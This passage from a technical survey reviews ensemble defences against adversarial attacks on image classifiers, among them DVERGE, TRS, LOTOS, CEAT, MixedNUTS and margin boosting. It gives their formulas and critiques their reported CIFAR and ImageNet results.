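$H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Rewarding it keeps some probability on the wrong classes, so the members' predictions for those classes can differ. The constants α and β set the strength of the two rewards. With ten classes, the measure works for at most nine members, because ten vectors in nine dimensions always span a volume of zero.

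ADP is meant to make an attack push the members towards different wrong classes, so that the correct class still has the highest average. But it measures diversity on the training images and does not control how the predictions change when an attacker alters the pixels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argue that such measures do not match the weaknesses the members share, and that the resulting ensembles remain easy to fool with transferred adversarial examples. The repeated white-box attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced ADP's accuracy from the reported 48.4% to zero.

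### Gradients that point in different directions: GAL and TRS

GAL, which Kariyappa and Qureshi also proposed in 2019, targets the gradients that attackers follow. Its main term adds the average cosine between the members' loss gradients to the training loss:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\left(\nabla_x L_i, \nabla_x L_j\right)$$

If the cosines are low, a small step that raises one member's loss should hardly affect the others. In the linear case, low cosines also move the ensemble's decision boundary further away. However, real networks' gradients change with the image, so two members' gradients may be at right angles at the original image but similar a short distance away. Yang and colleagues say that GAL, like ADP, is intuitive but did little to stop adversarial examples from transferring between members.

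TRS, published in 2021, tries to keep the gradients misaligned over a larger region by also making each member smoother. Suppose a member's gradient changes by at most β per unit of L2 distance. Its loss after a perturbation δ then satisfies

$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + \nabla_x L(x) \cdot \delta + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

When the attacker computes δ on another member, misaligned gradients keep the middle term small, but the last term can still be large. For a perturbation of length 0.5, the last term is 0.5 if β is 4 and 5 if β is 40, which is enough to turn a confident correct prediction into an error. TRS therefore penalises both the alignment of the gradients and how quickly they change.

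### Each member trained on another's weaknesses: DVERGE

DVERGE builds on the idea that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can add or remove. Networks trained on the same dataset tend to learn the same non-robust features, so Yang and colleagues tried to make the members rely on different ones.

The procedure begins with ordinary training, so that the members have learned useful features. It then takes two training images, for instance a cat $x$ and a truck $x_s$. PGD alters the truck within the perturbation budget until a hidden layer $l$ of member $j$ responds to it as much as possible as it does to the cat:

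$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \left\| f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x) \right\|^2 \quad \text{with } \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The result still looks like a truck, but member $j$ will probably classify it as a cat. DVERGE now trains every other member to label it as a truck. Member $i$ minimises

$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the truck. All the members take turns, and the procedure picks a new layer at random for each pass through the data. Yang and colleagues first considered a more direct objective, which would have made member $i$ as reluctant as possible to say "cat". They rejected it because that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge.

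Unlike adversarial training, DVERGE does not make a member learn from attacks on itself. The member can rely on fragile features that the others ignore, which helps preserve clean accuracy but leaves that member open to a direct attack. The two methods require a similar amount of computation because both run PGD on every training batch.

Yang and colleagues tested DVERGE on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks, averaging the members' probabilities with equal weights. They report that attacks almost stopped transferring between members, that the ensembles resisted transfer attacks better than ADP and GAL, and that adding members increased the benefit. For white-box attacks, they recommend combining DVERGE with adversarial training. Yu and colleagues later showed why adversarial training is needed when their MORA attack reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences they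 tested to zero or nearly zero.

### Why smoother members can become more alike

Smoothness makes a single network harder to fool, which is partly why TRS encourages it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, found that smoothness also has a drawback in an ensemble. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small Lipschitz constant limits the size of the gradient, whereas TRS limits how quickly the gradient changes.

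If the losses of two members both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, a perturbation of length ε can change each loss by at most $L\varepsilon$. The gap between the two losses can therefore grow by at most twice that amount:

$$|L_A(x+\delta) - L_B(x+\delta)| \le 2L\varepsilon + |L_A(x) - L_B(x)|$$

If two members have small Lipschitz constants and perform alike on clean images, they must also perform alike on attacked ones. This doesn't prove that more attacks will transfer between them, because both may resist the attack. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conjectured that more attacks would transfer, and tested this on ensembles of three ResNet-18s by capping how much each layer could stretch its input. As they lowered the cap, each network became more robust, but a larger share of the successful attacks on one network also fooled the others. They suggest that the cap leaves training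 less freedom, so separately trained networks end up with more similar parameters.

A higher transfer rate doesn't necessarily make the ensemble weaker. Suppose attacks fool an ordinary member on 80% of images and half of those attacks also fool a second member, a transfer rate of 50%. Then 40% of images fool both. If smoothing lowers the success rate against the first member to 40% but raises the transfer rate to 80%, only 32% of images fool both. Smoothing still helps in this example, but less than the improvement in each member would suggest.

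LOTOS aims to keep the smoothness and reduce the similarity. Each layer stretches some directions of its input more than others. If the matrix $A$ describes a layer in one member and $B$ the corresponding layer in another, let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the directions that each stretches most. LOTOS adds the penalty

$$\max\left(0, \|A v_B\| - m\right) + \max\left(0, \|B v_A\| - m\right)$$

where $m$ is the length it tolerates. A perturbation that one layer amplifies strongly should then have little effect on the other. One direction per layer was enough for the convolutional networks tested. Penalising only the first layers worked almost as well as penalising all of them. That makes it possible to combine different designs, whose later layers may not correspond but whose first layers all receive the same image.

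The table shows the percentage accuracy of three-member ensembles under attacks transferred from separately trained surrogates. DLA is another network design, and "capped" means each layer has a Lipschitz constant of about one.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DLA, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | DLA, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 26.7 | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| Capped | 35.2 | 32.8 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
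| LOTOS | 36.3 | 34.5 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| TRS | 30.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 23.2 |
| TRS, capped | 35.9 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| TRS with LOTOS | 41.5 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The cap accounts for most of the gain from LOTOS alone (4.9 of the 6.0 points for the ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10). TRS alone helped the DLA ensembles but not the ResNet-18s. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues combined the two methods at their default settings, so tuning might change the ranking. The combination also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 77.2% after ordinary training to 67.2% for the ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100.

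Another of their experiments separates the effect of training from that of averaging. Adding members helped substantially only when training had made them different. Under transfer attack, a single ordinary ResNet-18 had 16.1% accuracy, an ensemble of three had 16.4%, which is equal within error, and an ensemble of nine had 17.0%. Capped networks also gained little, going from 26.2% for one to 27.5% for nine. With LOTOS, accuracy rose from 32.2% with three members to 45.1% with nine.

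All these accuracies measure resistance to attackers who have only surrogate models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked individual members, but only to measure how often the adversarial examples transferred to other members. An attacker who follows the gradient of the combined output could lower accuracy much further.

### Attacking the whole ensemble during training

An ensemble's trainer can use adversarial training by attacking each member separately and training it on the resulting images, or by attacking the averaged prediction and training all the members together. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods and tested whether the ensemble did better than a single network of the same size.

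They used Wide ResNets, whose layers have many more channels than those of an ordinary ResNet, and averaged the members' probabilities with equal weights. For the comparison at equal size, they made one network 1.5 times as wide. The number of parameters in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so this network was about 2.25 times as large as the original, slightly larger than two originals together. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 after 500 steps of PGD through the complete model.

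| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Combining two separately trained networks was no better than widening one. Training the pair together added another five points, and the pair also had higher clean accuracy than the wider network (87% compared with 85%). This is the clearest evidence that an ensemble can use the same computation better than a single network. It also shows that the benefit depends on attacking the pair's average during training.

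A short attack made the undefended pair look more robust than it was. After 20 steps of PGD, the pair had 38% accuracy, compared with 9% for one undefended network, but after 500 steps this advantage had vanished. Averaging undefended networks didn't help against transferred examples either. On images altered to fool a Wide ResNet and a VGG-style network, one undefended network scored 26%, two scored 22% and four scored 24%. The jointly trained pair scored 85%.

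Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four members together and attacked each separately. On clean images, the members' accuracies ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, while the ensemble reached 87.6%. Under the strongest attack, the best member kept 43.9% and the worst 23.7%, but the ensemble kept 49.7%. The training loss depends only on the average, so nothing forces a member to perform well alone. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that members may be more confident on images where they are robust, which would give them more influence there. Because training tuned the average for equal weights, weighting members by their separate accuracies would disturb it.

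Ensembles of two and four members both scored 52% under 20 steps of PGD. The 49.7% for four members comes from a more thorough search, so it is not evidence that four did worse than two. Grefenstette and colleagues also tried a gating network, which computes separate weights for each image, and it performed about as well as the simple average.

### Voting among members that are already robust

Joint training isn't possible when the members are finished networks from different sources. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues studied how best to combine such networks. Their first ensemble with mixed training methods had three members, one trained with PGD, one with TRADES and one with MART. TRADES and MART are versions of adversarial training that balance clean and robust accuracy differently.

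Adding the logits of three members, trained with PGD, TRADES and MART, gave 51.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The TRADES and MART members did better alone, at 54.08% and 54.86%. On the images made to fool the sum, the TRADES member still had 65.5% accuracy and the MART member 66.8%, but the PGD member had only 48.8%. Many attacks had fooled only this weakest member, whose wrong logits then outweighed those of the other two. Devvrit and colleagues solved this by switching to a hard vote with equal weights rather than giving the weak member less influence.

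Testing an ensemble that votes requires an attack designed for voting. At each step, the researchers' attack takes the members that still label the image correctly, picks the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability, and changes the image to fool that member. It stops when the vote is wrong. The researchers combined this strategy with the two PGD-based parts of AutoAttack, leaving out the other two because they broke only one more image in a test on 1,000. Against the mixed vote, AutoAttack on the summed logits, the usual smooth substitute for the vote, left accuracy at 65.22%, while the combined attack lowered it to 57.32%.

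| Combination | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One TRADES network | 54.08% |
| Vote of three TRADES networks | 54.9% |
| Vote of two TRADES networks and one PGD-trained | 56.03% |
| Vote of one TRADES, one MART and one PGD-trained | 57.32% |

Three TRADES networks gained less than a percentage point from voting and did better with summed logits, which gave 56.4%. Replacing one of them with the PGD-trained network improved the vote, although that network scored only 46.94% alone. Devvrit and colleagues attribute this to diversity, which they measured by the average cosine between the perturbations that PGD finds for two networks. It was 0.485 for two TRADES networks and 0.20 for a TRADES and a PGD-trained network. A weaker but different member can thus improve a hard vote more than another strong member of the same kind. If the logits are summed without weights, however, that member can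 lower the ensemble's accuracy below that of its best member.

They then chose trios from a pool of seven robust networks. Attacking all 35 possible trios takes a lot of computation, so they attacked only the single networks and ranked the trios by how many of the resulting images each would still classify correctly. This ranking agreed moderately with the true one (a rank correlation of about 0.5), and the best trio was always among its top three. That trio had 59.84% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the best network in the pool.

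This 2.2-point gain required three times the computation of one network. Grefenstette and colleagues gained about as much by roughly doubling the size of a single network, though they used different networks and a weaker attack. The 2.2-point gain is also slightly optimistic because it is the best result among 35 trios. The attack, like the greedy one on ATHENA, follows only one member at each step, so a better search might reduce the gain further. An attack that used only the predicted labels was weaker than the white-box attack, so it gave no sign of gradient masking.

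### Concentrating on the images that members get wrong

Recent methods emphasise difficult images during training. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) proposed iGAT, which inspired one of the penalties that Jung and Song later used. Jung and Song's version acts only on images that the ensemble misclassifies, and lowers the highest probability that any member gives to a class, to stop one confident mistake from deciding the average.

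*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) concentrates on images on which the members disagree. In an ensemble of three, if members B and C both classify an attacked image correctly, or both get it wrong, member A can seldom change the outcome. If only one of them is right, A has the deciding vote. The paper's method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), therefore gives these images more weight when training A.

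CEAT attacks the averaged prediction and trains every member on the result. It also penalises A if its output for an attacked image $\tilde x$ differs from its output for the original:

$$e^{\mu |h_B(\tilde x) - h_C(\tilde x)|} \, \left\| f_A(\tilde x) - f_A(x) \right\|^2$$

Here $h_B$ and $h_C$ are the probabilities that the other members give to the correct class. With μ set to 5, the factor in front is 1 when these probabilities are equal and about 55 when they differ by 0.8. A similar term for clean images limits the drop in accuracy on them. These factors weight the training images, while the three members always count equally in the final average.

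Li and colleagues compared CEAT with adversarially trained versions of the earlier defences. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for three ResNet-20s under white-box attack with a budget of 0.031.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.64 | 42.56 | 34.70 |
| ADP | 84.19 | 45.98 | 36.05 |
| TRS | 80.38 | 45.74 | 39.06 |
| DVERGE | 85.38 | 48.72 | 44.27 |
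| Plain ensemble adversarial training | 85.51 | 56.36 | not reported |
| CEAT | 85.74 | 59.25 | 51.75 |

Under PGD, CEAT beats DVERGE by 10.5 points, but plain ensemble adversarial training, which lacks CEAT's extra terms, beats it by 7.6. DVERGE trained each member on attacks against that member, while the plain method used attacks against the members' average. The result agrees with the advantage Grefenstette and colleagues found for joint training. ADP, GAL and TRS also used attacks against the average, but their members were trained with a different optimizer, so their lower scores cannot be attributed to the diversity terms alone.

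CEAT's central idea, weighting images by disagreement, contributes little of the remaining gain. It added about 0.8 points under PGD, whether or not training included the term for clean images, and the unweighted penalty on changes in the output accounted for the rest. Li and colleagues tested these components only with PGD and a related attack, although they observed that raising μ improved accuracy under these weaker attacks and slightly lowered it under AutoAttack. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from making PGD less effective. The true improvement is unknown without an AutoAttack result for the plain method.

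Some of the figures for the older defences are also doubtful. The study reports that GAL's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.70% to exactly the same figure, 46.53%, with both three different ResNets and four identical ones. CEAT reached about 53% in both cases. Li and colleagues do not compare the ensembles with a single network, so their results do not show whether several small members use computation better than one larger network.

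### An ensemble of pruned networks

Jung and Song's Efficient Ensemble Defense (EED) avoids the computation needed to run several full networks. It starts with one adversarially trained network and makes 12 smaller versions by pruning, which removes parameters that seem unimportant. The 12 versions come from combining four measures of importance with three selections of the training data. EED then chooses a small group of these versions and trains them further together, using DVERGE's diversity term and the penalty inspired by iGAT.

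The choice of the group depends on a measure called robust diversity. If $p_1$ is the probability that an attack fools one randomly chosen member and $p_2$ the probability that it fools two, the measure is

$$1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

Suppose attacks fool each of three members on 40% of images. If the members fail independently, the probability $p_2$ that a given pair both fail is 0.16, and the measure equals 0.6. If instead 90% of images fool exactly one member and the other 10% fool all three, $p_2$ falls to 0.1 and the measure rises to 0.75. A majority vote is much safer in the second case.

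The method's strongest result is 52.35% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 48.02% for the original ResNet-18. The ensemble that achieved this has half the original parameters in total and uses dynamic inference, which runs the members one after another and stops early when their averaged prediction seems reliable. The advantage almost disappears in the study's main comparison, which is at 80% sparsity, where the whole ensemble has a fifth of the original parameters.

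| Model | Parameters | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 11.2 million | 48.02% |
| One ResNet-18, TRADES | 11.2 million | 51.48% |
| EED, 80% sparsity, dynamic inference | 2.2 million | 48.13% |
| EED, 50% sparsity, all members | 5.6 million | 50.76% |
| EED, 50% sparsity, dynamic inference | 5.6 million | 52.35% |

EED matched the original network with a fifth of its parameters and ran 1.86 times as fast, which is a useful saving. These results are weaker evidence that the ensemble is more robust. At 50% sparsity, 1.6 of the 4.3 points appeared only when the ensemble stopped early. Early stopping makes the number of voting members change abruptly from image to image, and a gradient attack cannot handle such jumps without a substitute for that step. Jung and Song do not explain how AutoAttack handled it, so the safer figure is 50.76%,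 which is less than one unpruned ResNet-18 achieved with TRADES.

EED can also use TRADES, and at 80% sparsity it scored 51.53%, practically the same as the single network. With MART it scored 48.53%, compared with 49.39% for the single network. In all these comparisons, EED needs less computation during use, but not during training. After the original network has trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), EED needs another 20 for pruning, 40 for fine-tuning the members and 80 for training them together.

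The tables also contain inconsistencies. The 52.35% result appears with a clean accuracy of 86.15% in one table and 88.07% in another. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the accuracies at 50% sparsity are all identical to those at 80%, although these are supposed to be different ensembles.

In Jung and Song's other tests, removing the penalty inspired by iGAT lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.13% to 36.37% at 80% sparsity. Clean accuracy also fell, from 86.13% to 74.16%, which is far below the original network's, so the penalty may mainly repair damage from heavy pruning. The choice of diversity term mattered much less. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.87% with ADP's term, 47.50% with GAL's and 48.13% with DVERGE's.

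## Choosing weights with the attacker in mind

Equal weights work well when the members are about equally hard to fool. They work much less well when an ordinary network is combined with an adversarially trained one, and weights fitted on clean images can be even worse.

Suppose a standard member labels 95% of clean images correctly and almost none under attack, while a robust member labels 87% of clean images correctly and about 50% under attack. Weights proportional to clean accuracy are 0.522 for the standard member and 0.478 for the robust one. The standard member has the larger weight, so it decides every label in a hard vote, as it does under the log-odds rule. A soft vote hardly helps, because if an attack drives the standard member's probability for a wrong class to nearly one, that class gets about 0.522 from that member alone, while the robust member can give the correct class at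 most 0.478.

Weights proportional to accuracy under attack instead give the robust member all the weight, so the ensemble loses the standard member's extra eight points of accuracy on clean images. A compromise is to weight each member by the average of its clean and robust accuracy. The averages are 47.5% for the standard member and 68.5% for the robust member, which gives the robust member a weight of 0.59. Whether 0.59 is enough depends on how confident that member remains under attack, which accuracy doesn't measure.

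### When the robust member's answer must survive

Let the robust member have weight $a$ in an average of probabilities. Write $h_k$ for its probability for class $k$ on the attacked image, and $g_k$ for the standard member's. The ensemble's probability for the correct class $y$ exceeds its probability for another class $k$ by

$$(1-a)(g_y - g_k) + a(h_y - h_k)$$

At worst, the attacker makes the standard member certain of class $k$, so that the first term equals $-(1-a)$. The correct class still wins if the robust member's margin satisfies

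$$h_y - \max_{k \ne y} h_k > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

At $a = 0.8$ the margin must exceed 0.25, and at $a = 0.6$ it must exceed 0.67. At $a = 0.5$ it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for probabilities, and smaller weights require even more. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, proved this condition and showed that relaxing it requires an assumption about the standard member. The robust member needs this margin on every image within the perturbation budget, not only on the original.

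The ensemble can still be right when the condition fails. Suppose $a = 0.7$, which requires a margin of 0.43, and the robust member gives 0.6 to cat, the correct class, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to frog. Its margin is only 0.3. If the attack makes the standard member certain of dog, dog wins by 0.51 to 0.42, but if the attack makes it certain of frog, cat still wins by 0.42 to 0.37.

Averaging logits gives no such guarantee, because the standard member's logits have no upper limit. Bai and colleagues also found in experiments that averaging probabilities gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

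The same threshold determines how much the standard member can help on clean images. If the robust member is wrong and the standard member assigns probability 1 to the correct class, the ensemble is right if the robust member's margin over that class is below $(1-a)/a$. A good weight therefore puts the threshold above the margins of the robust member's mistakes on clean images and below the margins of its correct predictions under attack.

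### How confident robust networks are

Such a threshold can exist only if the robust member is more confident in its correct answers under attack than in its mistakes on clean images. Bai and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that had 83.53% accuracy on clean images and 40.75% under AutoAttack. Its margin averaged 0.774 (median 0.933) on attacked images that it still classified correctly, and 0.434 (median 0.378) on clean images that it misclassified.

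The standard ResNet-18 showed the opposite pattern. Its average margin was 0.982 on clean images it labelled correctly and 0.998 on images it got wrong under PGD, so weighting the two members by confidence would give it more weight when it was wrong.

A margin of 0.933 satisfies the condition at any weight above 0.517. At that weight, about half of the robust member's correct answers under attack should stay correct whatever the standard member predicts, if AutoAttack came close to finding the smallest margins. Bai and colleagues tested this by varying the weight and running a new 20-step PGD attack on the mixture at each value. As the robust member's weight passed 0.5, accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of what that member achieved alone. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly as the weight increased further.

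A mixture of two Wide ResNets reached roughly 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under PGD. A single network of the same design, trained to balance the two accuracies by using a different perturbation budget for each image, reached 89.19% and 53.73%. The mixture could match those figures with another choice of weight. It therefore did not clearly beat a well-trained single network, and it takes two networks to run, but its owner can change the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining.

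### A separate weight for each image

A fixed weight is the same for clean and attacked images. Adaptive smoothing, the method Bai and colleagues built on this mixture, adds a third network that computes $a$ for each image from the internal signals of both members. They prove that setting $a$ by some function of the image would make the ensemble right whenever either member is right. The proof doesn't show how to find such a function, because the one they construct relies on the true label.

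The third network learns from clean and attacked images while the two members stay fixed. The members' own training images are misleading for this purpose because the robust ResNet-18 labelled 93.01% of them correctly under ten steps of PGD, but only 45.55% of test images. On training images, the robust member therefore seems accurate enough on its own, even when the attack targets it. Bai and colleagues compensated with a second loss that trains the third network to give more weight to a particular member for each kind of attack.

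The attacker can also target the third network, because an image that lowers $a$ makes the output depend on the standard member. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three versions of this network, each trained against a different attack.

| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD without the third network's gradient | PGD with it | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the third network's gradient | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 |
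| PGD with it | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 |
| The two PGD attacks in AutoAttack | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 |

The robust member alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack. The version in the first row appeared to lose almost no robustness under the attack it was trained on, but it lost 16.5 points when the attacker switched to AutoAttack. The version trained on the strongest attacks gained 11.7 points on clean images and lost four under AutoAttack. Adding an attack designed to lower $a$ reduced its accuracy by only another 0.14 points.

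On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, a better robust member had an accuracy of 75.22% on clean images and 42.67% under AutoAttack. With this member, the method reached 85.21% on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack, again gaining about ten points on the former and losing about four on the latter.

### Fitting four numbers: MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) achieved a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness without a third network. It uses one weight for all images and adjusts the members' confidence instead of varying the weight from image to image.

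The standard member casts a hard vote, putting a probability of one on its top class. This stops it from being more confident when it is fooled than when it is right. For the robust member, the method first rescales the logits of each image to have mean zero and variance one. It then adds a constant $c$ and applies GELU, a smooth function that pushes negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. If $u$ is the result, the new logit is

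$$s \, |u|^p \, \mathrm{sign}(u)$$

With $p = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, the gap between values of 2 and 1 grows from 1 to 7.5, while the gap between 1 and 0.9 grows only from 0.1 to 0.17. Large gaps widen much more than small ones, which stay small, and the member's top class almost never changes.

The method chooses $s$, $p$, $c$ and the weight $a$ using 1,000 images. It attacks the robust member once, with a version of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks that keeps the image with the smallest margin. It then stores the member's logits for the attacked images it still labels correctly and for the clean images it mislabels. For each of 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, it finds the threshold that 98.5% of the stored correct answers under attack exceed (99% on ImageNet). A threshold $q$ gives a weight of $1/(1+q)$, so $q = 0.25$ would give 0.8. The method keeps the combination that leaves the fewest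 clean mistakes above the threshold, because the standard member cannot correct those.

The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop. The attack takes about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and nearly three for ImageNet.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under attack. The CIFAR results are for a budget of 8/255. The standard members had zero accuracy under AutoAttack on all three datasets.

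| Dataset | Standard member, clean | Robust member | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 |

On CIFAR-100 the mixture gained 7.86 points on clean images and lost 0.87 under attack. The fitted weights of the robust member were 0.999, 0.986 and 0.997, but the other member can still decide the prediction. At a weight of 0.986, the robust member prevails only when its transformed margin exceeds 0.014, and the margin is often smaller than that on images where it is uncertain. The effect of an ensemble weight therefore depends on the scale of the outputs it multiplies.

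These gains are in clean accuracy. The mixture was less robust than its robust member on all three datasets, so it doesn't help someone who only wants the highest robust accuracy. Running the standard network as well also takes about a quarter more computation on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

A hard vote and a flattened transformation both obstruct gradients, so standard AutoAttack might have failed even if the ensemble was not robust. Bai and colleagues therefore computed the attack's gradients on a smooth substitute, which mixed the standard member's ordinary probabilities with the robust member's, mostly without the transformation. When they sent the robust member's gradient entirely through the transformation, CIFAR-100 accuracy under attack was 42.97%, higher than that of the robust member alone, and Square Attack succeeded on 12 images where the gradient attacks had failed.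 With the substitute, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack succeeded on no further images.

The 1,000 images used to fit the weights came from the test set, which could inflate the results. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was nearly the same on these images (41.60%) as on the rest of the test set (41.82%). On ImageNet, it was 60.80% on the fitting images and 57.93% on the rest. That difference could be due to chance at this sample size, but 57.93% is the more reliable figure because it excludes the images used for fitting.

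Fitting on only 100 CIFAR-100 images lowered accuracy under attack from 41.6% to 39.5%, measured on 1,000 images, and raised clean accuracy from 82.8% to 85.1%. The robust member labels about 43 of every 100 attacked images correctly, and 1.5% of 43 is less than one image, so the threshold depends on the one or two least confident images. In this case it was too high. Fitting on 1,000 images would still make the threshold depend on only about six of them.

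### Why stored adversarial images are not enough

Other methods could fit weights on attacked images in the same way as on clean ones. A researcher would attack the held-out split, store the attacked images and minimise the ensemble's loss on them. But changing the weights also changes which attack is most effective against the ensemble.

Bai and colleagues combined a robust ResNet-18 with a standard one. When they aimed PGD only at the robust member, accuracy rose as they gave the standard member more weight, because those perturbations hardly affected it. Weights fitted on such images would favour the standard member, and an attacker who recomputed the attack would then break the ensemble almost completely.

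MixedNUTS also stores attacks on the robust member, but it does not use the standard member's predictions on them. Its margin condition assumes that the standard member is always wrong under attack, so the fit gives that member no credit for correctly classifying images altered to fool the robust member. The ensemble's accuracy under a new attack on the whole mixture was still within half a percentage point of what it would be if exactly 98.5% of the robust member's correct answers were preserved. Measured accuracy was 41.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.03% under that condition, 69.71% compared with 70.00% on CIFAR-10, and 58.50% compared with 58.96% on ImageNet.

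### Weights as a min-max problem

The shortcut in MixedNUTS works because one member has no robustness worth protecting. When every member resists some attacks, the weights have to take account of attacks on the whole ensemble. With $L$ as the ensemble's cross-entropy, the problem for $n$ held-out images is

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \quad \text{with } w_m \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_m w_m = 1$$

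This has the form of adversarial training, but the members stay fixed and only their weights change. For any fixed perturbation, the loss of a soft vote is convex in the weights. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so choosing the weights would be easy if someone could find the worst perturbation for every set of weights. Finding that perturbation is hard, and PGD only approximates it.

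A natural procedure alternates between attacking the ensemble and refitting its weights. It starts with equal weights, attacks the ensemble and adds the resulting images to a stored set. It then refits the weights on the whole set and attacks again, repeating these steps until a new attack does no more damage than the stored images already do. A final attack on separate test images measures the ensemble's robustness.

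The procedure has to keep the old images. Suppose the attacker has two perturbations for one image. Member 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 under the first and 0.9 under the second, while member 2 gives it 0.9 and 0.2. Fitting the weights only to the first perturbation puts all the weight on member 2, and the attacker can then use the second to reduce the probability to 0.2. Fitting only to the second puts all the weight on member 1, and the attacker returns to the first. With both stored, the best weights are 0.54 for member 1 and 0.46 for member 2, which give the correct class a probability of 0.58 under either perturbation. If a third perturbation fools both members, only a new attack will reveal it.

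Weights that exactly minimise the ensemble's worst-case loss can never give a higher worst-case loss than the best single member, because they are allowed to put all the weight on that member. Equal weights don't guarantee this. When Devvrit and colleagues summed the logits of three robust networks, the sum scored about three points lower under AutoAttack than the best of the three. Changing the weights could have recovered at least those three points.

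An inexact search can also overestimate a member's robustness. If a member masks its gradients, PGD will fail against it, and the fit will give it more weight than its robustness justifies. The final test therefore needs attacks that were not used in the fitting, including one that does not rely on gradients.

### Margin boosting

The ensemble's designer can also add members to cover the perturbations that fool the existing ones. Boosting, the classical method for this, trains members one after another and concentrates each on the examples that earlier members get wrong.

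Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, start from a weighted hard vote over all the classifiers that a given design could produce. The margin is the share of the weight that votes for the correct class, minus the largest share for any other class. They look for the weights $Q$ that make the smallest margin as large as possible:

$$\max_{Q} \; \min_{(x,y), \, k \ne y, \, \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \left( Q_y(x+\delta) - Q_k(x+\delta) \right)$$

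Here $Q_k$ is the share of the weight on classifiers that vote for class $k$, and the minimum runs over all training images, wrong classes and perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the solution labels every training image correctly under every permitted perturbation if the available classifiers meet a condition. For any way the attacker spreads importance over combinations of an image, a wrong class and a perturbation, some available classifier must choose the correct class noticeably more often than the listed wrong one. They also prove that no other boosting method can give the same guarantee under a weaker condition.

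An earlier method, RobBoost, counts an image as correctly classified by a member only if the member classifies every perturbation of it correctly. If three perturbations of an image each fool a different one of three members, RobBoost counts the image as misclassified by all three, even though their majority vote is correct under each perturbation.

The theoretical algorithm adapts to the attacker through its training examples. In every round, it gives more importance to the combinations that have fooled the members so far and trains a new member on them. It returns all the members with equal weights. This ensemble can still approximate the best $Q$, because a useful classifier may appear in several rounds, and its total weight is its share of the rounds.

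The error bound is far too loose for practical ensembles. It grows with the number of colour values in an image, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. After five rounds it is still far above the largest possible margin, and a useful bound would take millions of rounds.

The practical version, MRBoost, creates adversarial images by attacking the summed logits of all the members, including the one being trained, and trains only that newest member on them. It also replaces the usual loss with one that explicitly lowers the logits of the wrong classes. Each new ResNet-18 starts from its predecessor's parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

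| Model | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First MRBoost member alone | 81.34 | 51.92 |
| Five ResNet-18s trained end to end as one model | 82.61 | 51.73 |
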